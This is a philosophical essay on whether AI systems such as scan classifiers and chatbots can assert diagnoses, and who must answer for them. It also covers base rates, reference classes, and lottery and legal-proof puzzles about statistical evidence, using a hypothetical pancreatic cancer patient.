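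A change in treatment can cause the same problem even within one hospital. Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the records was real. Durán, following Theunissen and Browning, explains that it reflected differences in the care patients received, while doctors expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone. If a hospital relied on the prediction and gave asthmatic patients less care, their risk would rise and the prediction would become inaccurate.

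Defenders of reliable grounds can answer that a process supports a claim only under the conditions in which it is reliable, so a hospital must test the system on its own patients and keep testing it. This reply is sound, but it has the odd consequence that the same program could process the same scan and print the same sentence in two hospitals, and the sentence could be proper in only one of them. The program might have no way to detect which hospital it was in. A norm that requires only reliability is compatible with this, but someone who thinks that a speaker should be able to recognise when her grounds have failed will see it as a reason to require more.

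One partial remedy is to tell users about a system's limits. For example, users of a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs can know that it learned mainly from images of light skin and is probably less reliable on darker skin. Theunissen and Browning, who discuss this case, call such information an institutional explanation. It covers who built a system and why, how they tested it, which patients it works for and who checks it over time. They think an accuracy score means little to a doctor without this information.

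### Answering a challenge

A patient who is told "You have pancreatic cancer" may ask how the system knows. Gerken requires a speaker to be able to articulate reasons, which would rule out a classifier that can only repeat its score. His norm doesn't require knowledge, so some philosophers who reject the knowledge norm would still not let a merely reliable system assert. Process reliabilists are more lenient, since they accept Peter's counting even though he may be unable to say why it works.

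An institutional explanation answers the patient's question if she is asking why she should trust this system with scans like hers. Theunissen and Browning point out that a dermatologist would defend her own reliability similarly, by describing her training and the kinds of skin on which she is most confident. But the patient may want to know what in her own scan led to the diagnosis. Developers usually try to answer this with a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the system has given its output. One common type is a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

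*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reviews the case against these explanations before defending them. Critics say that post hoc explanations only approximate what the system does. Cynthia Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. A saliency map can also show which part of an image affected a network's output without showing what the network detected there, and Holm notes that doctors tend to fill this gap with whatever they consider important. In one study, explanation methods produced maps that looked reassuring even for untrained networks.

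Defenders of inexact explanations argue that they can still be useful. Holm compares them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but helps people understand them. Hatherley and colleagues point out that we rely on human experts even though the reasons they give often don't match how they reached their judgments. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's output. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other studies found that explanations increased overreliance or worsened the combined performance of people and machines, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the design.

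These results support giving explanations to doctors, but they don't show that the system has reasons that would justify its conclusions. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations can help clinicians to justify *their* decisions. If a map leads a radiologist to a lesion that she can see for herself, she has her own grounds for the diagnosis, and it hardly matters whether the map was faithful to the network. If she can't recognise anything on the scan, she can't check the diagnosis this way, and the only reason she can give the patient for it is the system's track record.

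## Whether an AI system asserts anything, and who answers for what it says

Understanding, knowledge and reliable grounds are standards for speakers who assert things. If a machine that prints "This patient has pancreatic cancer" asserts nothing, none of the three applies to it, any more than to a thermometer that reads 39 degrees. But a person or organisation may still have to answer for the sentence, and would then need the understanding, knowledge or reliable grounds.

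Some philosophers deny that a language model's sentences mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that they lack literal meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees, but thinks that users treat the sentences as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can learn from them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds instead that chatbots express claims that can be true or false. Even if the sentences are meaningful, a model may not be asserting them, since people can utter a meaningful and true sentence without asserting it.

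### A function and something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a speaker can assert only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. A language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict the next piece of a text, doesn't meet this requirement. If it continues "The scan shows" with "a mass in the pancreas", the job of those words is to be a likely continuation, whatever any scan shows. Fine-tuning, a later round of training, can change this. When developers reward a model for correct answers, or for answers that match a source document, it comes to produce certain sentences partly because similar sentences were accurate. Butlin and Viebahn therefore allow that such a model may meet the requirement. The same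 reasoning seems to apply to a scan classifier, because its developers trained it for accuracy.

The sanction requirement comes from Butlin and Viebahn's view that assertion is a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that, to meet this requirement, hearers must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can easily keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Fine-tuning on human ratings also makes a model's later answers depend on how credible people found its earlier ones. But Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility isn't bad for chatbots. They say two older systems, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about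 some feature of itself or its surroundings.

They support this with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its credibility and it responds to their reports, yet it doesn't seem to assert anything. This shows that tracking and responding are not enough for assertion. It is weaker evidence that a speaker must also have something to lose, because the thermometer lacks much else. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't explain or defend a reading, and they think the example becomes less convincing if we imagine that it could. They also see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a toddler, so the requirement may exclude some human speakers too.

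### Brandom and the testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can assert, and their argument has only two premises:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks of an assertion as a commitment to defend the claim with reasons, accept what follows from it and reject what it rules out. If you say that a coin is pure copper, you commit yourself to accepting that it conducts electricity and rejecting the claim that it is aluminium. Some of these commitments concern action. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no intention of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't understand what the words mean. Other people hold speakers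 to their commitments by criticising them, ignoring them in future or, in cases of professional malpractice, punishing them.

Brandom contrasts human speakers with a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. He calls the parrot a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot has made no claim for her to accept. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like these squawks. They grant that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured and not green, but say that it can't stop at a red light or answer for failing to stop. The point about stopping no longer applies to every system, since Williams and Bayne mention conversational systems with bodies that act on their surroundings, but the point about answering for a failure is harder to meet.

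Sparrow and Flenady argue that if machines can't testify, a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. They call this problem the testimony gap. Someone who vouches for an output takes on the commitment that the machine can't make. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

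"Worthless" is too strong. Someone who had lived with the parrot for a month would have good reason to look for something red when it squawked, even if nobody had vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady reply that she would be responsible for the belief she formed. That is true, but the squawk was evidence before she drew any conclusion from it. Their argument supports the narrower claim that a machine's output isn't testimony, so anyone who relies on it relies either on a correlation or on another person's word.

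### Cooperative speech

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should. His argument doesn't start from responsibility.

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
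4. A speaker can assert only if it is able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. A speaker has that ability only if it can speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models cannot assert.

He takes the idea of cooperation from Grice, who held that speakers fit what they say to the shared purpose of a conversation by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Discursive respect is a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.

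The argument for step 2 is moral. When two people depend on each other in a joint project and one respects the other's goals, the other ought to respect hers in return, since otherwise he is taking advantage of her. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk off while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot never had discursive respect for you, because if it had, you would have owed it the same respect. He suggests that we owe present models nothing because disrespect can't make them feel small or harm them in other ways.

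The browser tab example is convincing about what users owe a chatbot, but less convincing about what the chatbot can do. Almotahari accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who has no duty to return it, because the two are so unequal. A chatbot and its user might be another unequal pair. He could reply that talk with small children isn't cooperative conversation in Grice's sense, and that they assert things only in a looser, everyday sense. But then his conclusion leaves open whether chatbots also assert things in that sense.

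He also argues more directly that developers train language models to produce plausible text without regard to whether it is true, and that a speaker who is indifferent to the truth doesn't respect the hearer's wish to learn it. This argument fits pre-training well but applies much less to models fine-tuned for correctness.

### The edge of assertion

Williams and Bayne think there are good arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots give information, and this is arguably part of their function. They also seem to use words for different purposes, since people who worry about a false answer to a factual question don't mind falsehoods in a story they asked for. Chatbots can defend and explain what they have said, and retract it when someone shows that it lacks support. But critics argue that chatbots don't understand their sentences, have no beliefs or intentions,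 can't keep track of what their hearers think, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion.

Williams and Bayne respond that chatbots have many of these features in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who says "zoo!" when her parents ask what she did today. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo, although she may have only a hazy idea of what she is saying. They call this proto-assertion, and say that it is related to assertion as a child's first hesitant steps are to walking. Marsili similarly holds that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

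Green and Michel object that asserting, like betting, doesn't come in degrees. Nobody can half place a bet, but someone can have some of the abilities needed for betting and lack others. Williams and Bayne need only this for their comparison.

Treating an AI system as a proto-asserter makes it less clear which epistemic standard applies. People correct toddlers but rarely blame them, and nobody minds if a toddler says something false about the zoo. That leniency would be inappropriate for a cancer diagnosis, so a hospital whose software is only a proto-asserter still needs someone who can fully answer for its output.

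Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suggest asking of each proposed norm of assertion whether a machine could follow it. Their list includes the rules that a speaker must assert only what is true, what she has warrant for (roughly, justification), what she knows, what she believes she knows, and what she rationally believes she knows. They don't go through the list themselves. Cappelen doubts that there is any such category as assertion, and Dever is sympathetic to the view that a speaker who applies a predicate to something has already committed herself.

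A classifier conforms to the truth rule whenever its output is true, as a stopped clock does twice a day. To follow the rule, a system must also give true outputs *because* they are true, and training that rewards accuracy may produce something like this. A machine also seems able to follow the warrant rule, if a reliable process is enough for warrant. The rules about believing that one knows are much harder for a machine to follow, because a program that only turns a scan into a score seems to have no beliefs about its own knowledge.

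Cappelen and Dever predict that philosophers will find existing theories of assertion too closely modelled on people, and will set aside the human details until some notion of assertion fits machines. They expect this to be the notion that gives hearers the most knowledge, which makes the knowledge norm tempting. Williams and Bayne think this is unlikely to succeed, because someone would have to develop the new theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones. They are right that a theory shouldn't be accepted just because it allows machines to make assertions.

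### Responsibility and function

Sparrow and Flenady note that most writers on the ethics of AI deny that machines can be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady agree, because they think it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse. People tell remorse from irritation by someone's face and tone of voice, and machines don't have expressive bodies of the right kind. Sparrow and Flenady ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but they think any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would serve their argument just as well.

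But the widespread agreement is about full moral responsibility, and assertion may require less. A six-year-old who tells her mother that the dog has got out has asserted something, although nobody treats her as a full moral agent. Her mother can ask how she knows and expect her to take it back if the dog is asleep upstairs. So Sparrow and Flenady have to show that machines lack even this modest kind of responsibility, not just that they aren't full moral agents.

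This is easy to show for a classifier that can only return a score. A language model is a harder case because it can give reasons and withdraw a claim. But if a patient's biopsy result shows that the model was wrong and it withdraws its claim, it may still make the same mistake with the next patient unless someone has stored the correction. A doctor who repeated mistakes she had admitted would soon lose her colleagues' trust, and she would have reason to care. When a model withdraws a claim, it is doubtful that anyone has committed to avoiding the same mistake in future.

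In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr proposes extending the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots. He argues that we can only describe what they do with words like "state" and "promise", which normally imply that the speaker owes the hearer something. If chatbots can't owe anyone anything, he thinks, we have no language for describing them. This is a weak reason for extending the notion, because people also say that the printer "says" the ink is low, as Almotahari points out, and they don't hold the printer responsible.

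The other disputed premise is that assertion requires responsibility. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller challenge it by asking why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. They argue that the computer's announcement has the same function, sounds the same to passengers and gives them knowledge in the same way. Almotahari argues that passengers gain the knowledge differently, because they can rely on the employee's concern to get things right for them, whereas the computer is more like an animal that gives reliable signals.

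Passengers may not care about this difference. But the example doesn't show that the computer asserts anything, because the airport may have been the speaker in both cases. If the announcement sends everyone to the wrong gate, they will complain to the airport whether a person or a computer made it.

### Speaking for someone else

Philosophers call it proxy assertion when one party says the words but another makes the assertion and is responsible for it. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The daughter says the words, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. Nickel thinks that ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department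 implicitly endorses whatever the system sends out, so the fines come from the department.

Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such principal, meaning a person or organisation it speaks for. When it answers a question about geography, nobody at the company has written the answer or even thought about it. They also cite Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between two kinds of proxy. A person who reads out a script only conveys someone else's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks, so she must be capable of asserting.

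A hospital could use both kinds of proxy for one diagnosis. If its staff write the sentence "Your scan shows pancreatic cancer" and choose the score at which the software sends it, the software is a conduit. If a language model then answers the patient's questions in its own words, it is more like a spokesperson. Even if machines can't assert anything, the hospital can be the speaker of the fixed sentence. It is less clear who is speaking when the model explains what the diagnosis means.

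Löhr argues that proxy accounts fail for sophisticated chatbots. He accepts that Amazon owes you an apology if you order chocolate through its Alexa and receive socks. He then imagines a future Alexa that is still learning from its owner and wrongly tells her that the sun is shining. Amazon would have to answer for selling a defective product, but he thinks it would be odd to hold the company to that remark. This seems right for small talk with a household device, but it is less convincing for a hospital, which sends patients their results so that they will act on them.

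According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a chatbot can't legally speak, so either the user or the company must answer for harm that its words cause. The paper cites a defamation case in Georgia in which OpenAI argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. A company could be liable without having asserted anything, just as a hospital may have to pay for harm done by a faulty infusion pump.

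### Who needs the standing in the scan example

None of these philosophers works through a cancer diagnosis like Derek's, so we have to infer what their accounts imply for it. That depends on who the speaker is.

If the system is the speaker, it must itself meet the norm of assertion. Suppose Derek opens a web page that says "You have pancreatic cancer", and nobody has endorsed the message. Under the understanding view, the system must grasp why Derek's scan led to this diagnosis. Under the knowledge view, it must know that Derek has cancer, which may require it to have beliefs. Under the reliable-grounds view, it may only need to run a process that works well on scans like Derek's, though Lackey's version also requires evidence that would make the diagnosis reasonable to believe.

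Whether a diagnosis is second-hand also depends on what counts as the system. A language model that receives only a classifier's label is in Matilda's position. If the two programs together are the speaker, the diagnosis is no longer second-hand, because part of the speaker processed the scan. Even then, combining them doesn't produce understanding if neither program grasps the reasons for the diagnosis.

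Now suppose the speaker is the hospital. It has decided to endorse every result above a certain score, and its software sends Derek a letter under the hospital's name before any employee has seen his result. This is a little like a doctor signing blank diagnosis letters for a machine to fill in later. Even so, the hospital may have reliable grounds, provided its staff tested the classifier on the hospital's own patients and the people who approved the letters relied on those tests.

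It is less clear that the hospital knows the diagnosis, because no one who works there yet believes that Derek has cancer. The hospital can know this only if an organisation can know something that none of its members knows. People sometimes talk this way, as when they say that a bank knows a customer's balance although no employee has looked it up. Under the understanding view, somebody at the hospital would have to understand why Derek's scan led to this diagnosis. The tests can't provide that understanding, because they show how well the classifier performs in general. Fabiola, the physicist who announced her teams' results, could at least count on each team to understand its own part. If the hospital has no such team, a radiologist would have to examine the scan before the letter went out.

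If a clinician reads the classifier's result and tells Derek that he has cancer, she is asserting it, whether or not the machine did, so she herself needs the standing to assert it. Sparrow and Flenady observe that writers on medical AI tend to want a human to stay responsible for diagnoses in this way.

For reliable grounds in Lackey's sense, the clinician needs evidence that the classifier works on patients like Derek. Sparrow and Flenady similarly hold that people who vouch for a machine usually need some way of telling whether it is working properly, but not always a full explanation of how it works. It may be enough that someone whose peers trust her judgment has watched the machine perform reliably over time. If the diagnosis is true and the clinician's evidence is good enough, she may also know it, much as Sarah knew from the laboratory's report that her patient was anaemic. On the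 understanding view, the clinician must be able to say what in the scan points to cancer. If she can't, she should tell Derek only that the software has flagged his scan.

If Derek challenges the diagnosis, "the software said so" won't justify it. Sparrow and Flenady, using the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between excuses and justifications, say that this answer only excuses the speaker, and that a justification would have to give reasons for trusting the machine. They also warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they were in no position to vouch for. A hospital would risk this injustice if it told its clinicians to deliver every result as their own diagnosis without giving them the classifier's test record or letting them disagree with its results.

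## Whether success over many cases supports a statement about one

Suppose the hospital does give its clinicians the classifier's test record. The record covers thousands of earlier patients, but the clinician wants to make a statement about Derek. Estimating Derek's chances from the record takes some arithmetic. A harder problem is that in some cases even a very high probability doesn't seem to entitle anyone to state a conclusion without qualification.

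### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of the patients who have pancreatic cancer and correctly clears 95 per cent of those who don't. These figures are its sensitivity and specificity. But Derek needs to know what proportion of the patients it flags really have cancer, and that depends on how common the cancer is among the people who come for a scan.

Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of patients who have cancer and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who do not. If 1 per cent of 10,000 patients have cancer, it flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 495 of the 9,900 who do not. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15 per cent. If half of the 10,000 have cancer, the same classifier raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95 per cent are right.

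| Patients with cancer, out of 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 425 | 76% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |

In the middle row, the proportion of people who later develop the disease is roughly the same as in REDMOD's test (219 of 1,462), but the table's error rates are invented.

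The last column gives the share of all patients, ill or healthy, whom the classifier sorts correctly, which is often called its "accuracy". This figure is a poor guide for Derek because it falls slightly as the alarms become more trustworthy. In the top row, a program that declared everyone healthy without examining any scans would be 99 per cent accurate, more than the classifier. A clinician there who told every flagged patient "You have pancreatic cancer, and the system is 95 per cent accurate" would give the wrong diagnosis about 85 per cent of the time.

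The calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result is 18 times as likely from a patient with cancer as from one without it (90 divided by 5), so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and even odds become 18 to 1.

### Which group Derek belongs to

The starting odds have to come from some group of patients, and Derek belongs to many, such as people who have abdominal scans at this hospital, people with severe abdominal pain, and men of his age. Cancer is more common in some of these groups than in others, so the odds depend on which group is used. This is the reference class problem. The obvious advice is to use the narrowest group for which good figures exist, but narrower groups contain fewer patients, so their figures are less reliable. The group of people exactly like Derek contains only Derek, and nobody knows whether its cancer rate is 0 or 100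 per cent.

The classifier's error rates also vary between groups. It may correctly identify 95 per cent of people without cancer overall, but far fewer of those with a chronically inflamed pancreas, which can look like cancer on a scan. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) discuss a child with heart disease whom an AI system flags as likely to react badly to a drug. They want the clinician to ask whether anyone has validated the system on comparable children, and whether its probability "can reasonably be treated as knowledge" for this patient.

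Sometimes the evidence is so strong that the choice of group hardly matters. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, examine the case of Martell Chubbs, whom an American court convicted of a 1977 murder. Only a DNA match linked him to the crime. According to the program TrueAllele, the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start from the roughly 800,000 Black men then living in California, which gives odds of about two trillion to one that the DNA came from Chubbs. Starting from a group of 18 million would still give odds of 90 billion to one.

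But another laboratory had earlier put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000. At that rate, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by coincidence, and the match alone would make it only about 1 per cent likely that the DNA came from Chubbs. A classifier that multiplies the odds by 18 is much closer to the weaker figure, so a hospital that uses one has to choose a group carefully.

### Lottery tickets and looters

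Now suppose that the hospital has solved these problems and that the probability of cancer, given everything in Derek's file, is 99.9 per cent. The lottery case is the standard reason to doubt that the clinician can even then say "You have pancreatic cancer".

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two ticket holders. One has a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning and hasn't yet heard the result of the draw. The other has a ticket in a smaller lottery and doesn't find his number among the winning numbers in the newspaper. Newspapers make mistakes, so there is still a one in a million chance that his ticket won. Most people say that he knows his ticket lost and that she doesn't know that hers lost, although the probabilities are the same.

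Enoch and his co-authors discuss knowledge, but assertion seems to follow the same pattern. If a lottery ticket holder told a friend "My ticket lost" and the friend then learned she had relied only on the odds, the friend could fairly object that she had no right to say it. Williamson used cases like this to support the knowledge norm.

The lottery is a problem for any view on which a good success rate is enough for assertion. Someone who says "That ticket lost" about every ticket will be right 999,999 times in a million, a higher rate than any radiologist's. Computational reliabilism avoids this problem only because Durán requires more than a success rate. But the lottery doesn't refute every norm weaker than knowledge. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith is inclined to think that the ticket holder isn't even justified in believing that her ticket lost. If he is right,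 a justification norm also forbids her assertion. He acknowledges that this is not the standard view.

Courts face a similar puzzle. In one of Smith's examples, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that one of them paid. Joe is among the 100, and nothing else connects him with the theft. He is 99 per cent likely to be a thief, but no court should convict him on that evidence. Smith adds that telling Joe's family and employer that he was a looter would also wrong him. Yet if an eyewitness testified to seeing Joe steal a television, and the television was found in his possession, a court might well convict, even though the probability of his guilt could be below 99 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats such puzzles as a key challenge to using probability theory to analyse legal proof.

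The reaction to Joe's case may not carry over completely to diagnosis, because a diagnosis accuses nobody. But nobody is accused in the lottery case either, and people still deny that the ticket holder has knowledge. Amit Pundik objects that people willingly rely on statistics in medical diagnosis. Enoch and his co-authors reply that this shows a willingness to *act* on statistics, which is compatible with denying that anyone knows the diagnosis. Their reply fits Derek's scan well, since a 15 per cent chance of cancer may be an excellent reason for further tests, and a doctor can order them without telling him that he has cancer.

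The same distinction applies to *Justice in epistemic gaps* (Ross 2021), which argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on the basis of statistics alone. In some lawsuits over harmful drugs, for example, nobody can show which of several companies harmed a particular person, and leaving that person without compensation may be a serious injustice. This is a good argument about who should pay, but it doesn't entitle anyone to assert that a particular company caused the harm.

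### A causal link to the patient

If the ticket holder doesn't lack probability, she must lack something else. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspects that people want an appropriate causal connection between the evidence and the fact, which such cases lack. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six out of ten taxis in town belong to the Red Cab company. Even if a red taxi caused the accident, Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains why it did nor results from the accident. A witness's statement that the taxi looked red would supply a causal connection, because the taxi would have looked red to the witness because it was red. So would evidence that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening which turned into a drunken brawl, since the party would help to explain the accident.

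A scan fits this account well. If Derek has a tumour, it changed the tissue, which changed the image, which raised the score. His smoking, if he smokes, would be more like the party, because smoking can cause the disease.

The word "appropriate" has to exclude many causal chains, however. One example involves the classifier that responded to a mark left by one hospital's scanner. Derek's tumour may have caused the pain that led his doctor to refer him to that hospital, where the scanner left the mark. This chain connects the tumour to the score, but it supports the diagnosis only very weakly, because every healthy patient at that hospital has the same mark.

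Smith and Schmidt both object that Thomson's test gives no guidance when it is needed. If Derek is healthy, no tumour caused his score, so we would have to know whether he is ill before we could tell whether the evidence passes the test. This objection is serious for a standard of proof, because a court has to apply the standard to the evidence in front of it, but less serious for a norm of assertion. Under the knowledge norm, whether an assertion is proper already depends on facts the speaker may be unable to check, and DeRose's distinction between primary and secondary propriety deals with speakers who reasonably get those facts wrong.

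### What would have happened if Derek were healthy

Enoch and his co-authors propose a different test, which is whether a belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. (Sensitivity in the medical sense, such as the 90 per cent figure, concerns patients who have the disease. The philosophers' sense concerns what would have happened if this patient didn't have it, which is closer to specificity.) If the first ticket had won, its holder would still have expected it to have lost, because the odds would have been the same. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed its number.

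If the classifier responded to Derek's tumour, it would most probably have cleared him had he not had one, because his scan would have looked different. But suppose Derek also has an inflamed pancreas, which he would have had even without the tumour, and the classifier responded to that. It would then have flagged him even if he had no cancer, so its correct diagnosis is insensitive. The specificity figure doesn't show which of these happened, because it averages over all healthy patients, and the question is about Derek with his inflammation and without his tumour.

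Smith gives counterexamples in both directions. A witness truthfully reports that a Blue Bus caused an accident, but she has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge may properly rely on it. Joe may have stolen his television on impulse and would otherwise have left without one. If so, the statistics against him are sensitive, but they are still not enough to convict him. Enoch and his co-authors claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, so these examples weaken their view less than they would a strict requirement of sensitivity.

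They don't think that courts should value such things for their own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system whose judges convict only on knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and most patients would presumably choose the more accurate of two diagnostic systems. But a hospital can use the more accurate system without letting it make unqualified statements. A court that finds a company 70 per cent likely to be liable has to rule one way or the other, whereas a doctor can tell Derek the probability.

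### How easily the answer could have been false

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false. Safety theorists judge this by how little would have to be different for the belief to be false, rather than by how probable that is. A losing lottery ticket would have won if the balls had tumbled slightly differently, so the belief that it lost is unsafe, however long the odds.

For a scan, the small differences would include Derek breathing at the wrong moment or a technician choosing another contrast setting. For a language model, they would include a user wording a question slightly differently. If one of these would have produced a false answer, the correct answer was partly luck. Safety is easier to test than sensitivity, because developers can easily repeat a question or change an irrelevant detail, whereas nobody can rescan Derek without his tumour.

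Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models in this way on everyday tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Their 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

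Some of that drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 attempts. If the models had made errors at random about 3 per cent of the time, they would have managed only about 61 per cent. They did better because most of their errors fall on a few questions, and they answer most of the others correctly every time. These few are hard to predict from results on similar questions. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures in only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused little difficulty.

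This means that most of the models' correct answers are probably quite safe and a few are not, but you can't tell which from a single-try score. A user who gets a correct answer to one version learns little about whether the model would have failed on the next.

The results don't apply directly to medicine. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores exaggerate how fragile ordinary answers are. Counting mugs also differs from reading medical scans, although 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, which is a concern for language models that read images. A typical scan classifier returns the same score whenever it processes the same file, so running it again would not test whether its answer is stable. A medical version of the test would need several scans of the same patient taken minutes apart, or copies of one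 scan with small changes that no radiologist would think important. If the patient's diagnosis changed between them, the classifier would lack safe grounds for that patient, even if its average accuracy was excellent.

### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith's own proposal is that evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if the claim being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than it being true. The proposal starts from what people say when evidence turns out to be misleading. A lottery ticket can "just so happen" to win against odds of a million to one, and although its holder is amazed, there is nothing to investigate. If a witness says she saw a Blue Bus and the bus was red, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps she lied, the light was bad, or somebody had painted the wrong logo on the bus.

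Smith says that evidence of this kind can still be weak. A witness may be able to go wrong in so many ways that her testimony isn't very probable, even though each error would have an explanation. He therefore allows a standard of proof to require both normic support and a high probability. The scan needs both as well. Where 1 per cent of patients have cancer, 85 per cent of the alarms will be false, even if something in the image explains each false alarm.

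Schmidt and colleagues apply Smith's test to COMPAS, a program used in American courts that uses 137 items of information to estimate how likely a convict is to reoffend. Its high score for Eric Loomis contributed to his six-year sentence. They argue that this score gives no normic support, because people with the same features as Loomis often don't reoffend, and it would need no explanation if he didn't either. A mother who has watched her son sink into drugs and crime for years is better placed to say that he will continue, because it would call for an explanation if he suddenly stopped.

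Smith thinks a conviction based only on a DNA database match would fail his test, because an innocent person might match by chance. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the best explanation of the match is that Chubbs left the DNA at the scene. The alternative requires a second man with a matching profile and a huge coincidence. A critic could object that the coincidence is a bad explanation only because it is so improbable, which would bring back the statistics Smith wanted to avoid. Schmidt and colleagues answer that the two explanations also differ in their causes, since one traces both samples to a single person and the other requires two people.

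The scan classifier can meet this standard only when cancer is the best explanation of the alarm. At 1 per cent prevalence, the better explanation is usually that something harmless in a healthy pancreas triggered the classifier.

### Ticket or witness

Sarah Moss has proposed that legal proof requires knowledge. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, she holds that a person knows something only if they can rule out the relevant possibilities in which it is false. The lottery odds don't rule out the possibility that this ticket won. Much of medical diagnosis similarly consists of ruling out other diseases that could produce the same findings. If pancreatic inflammation is a relevant possibility for Derek, then on Moss's account a classifier that can't distinguish it from a tumour would not support knowledge that he has cancer.

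It is hard to say when a possibility is relevant. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues against Moss's account, which he thinks depends crucially on a moral norm. Roughly, the norm is that people should keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a generalisation. It is easy to see why one owes this to Joe. In a diagnosis, medical reasons alone may make inflammation relevant, whether or not one accepts the moral norm.

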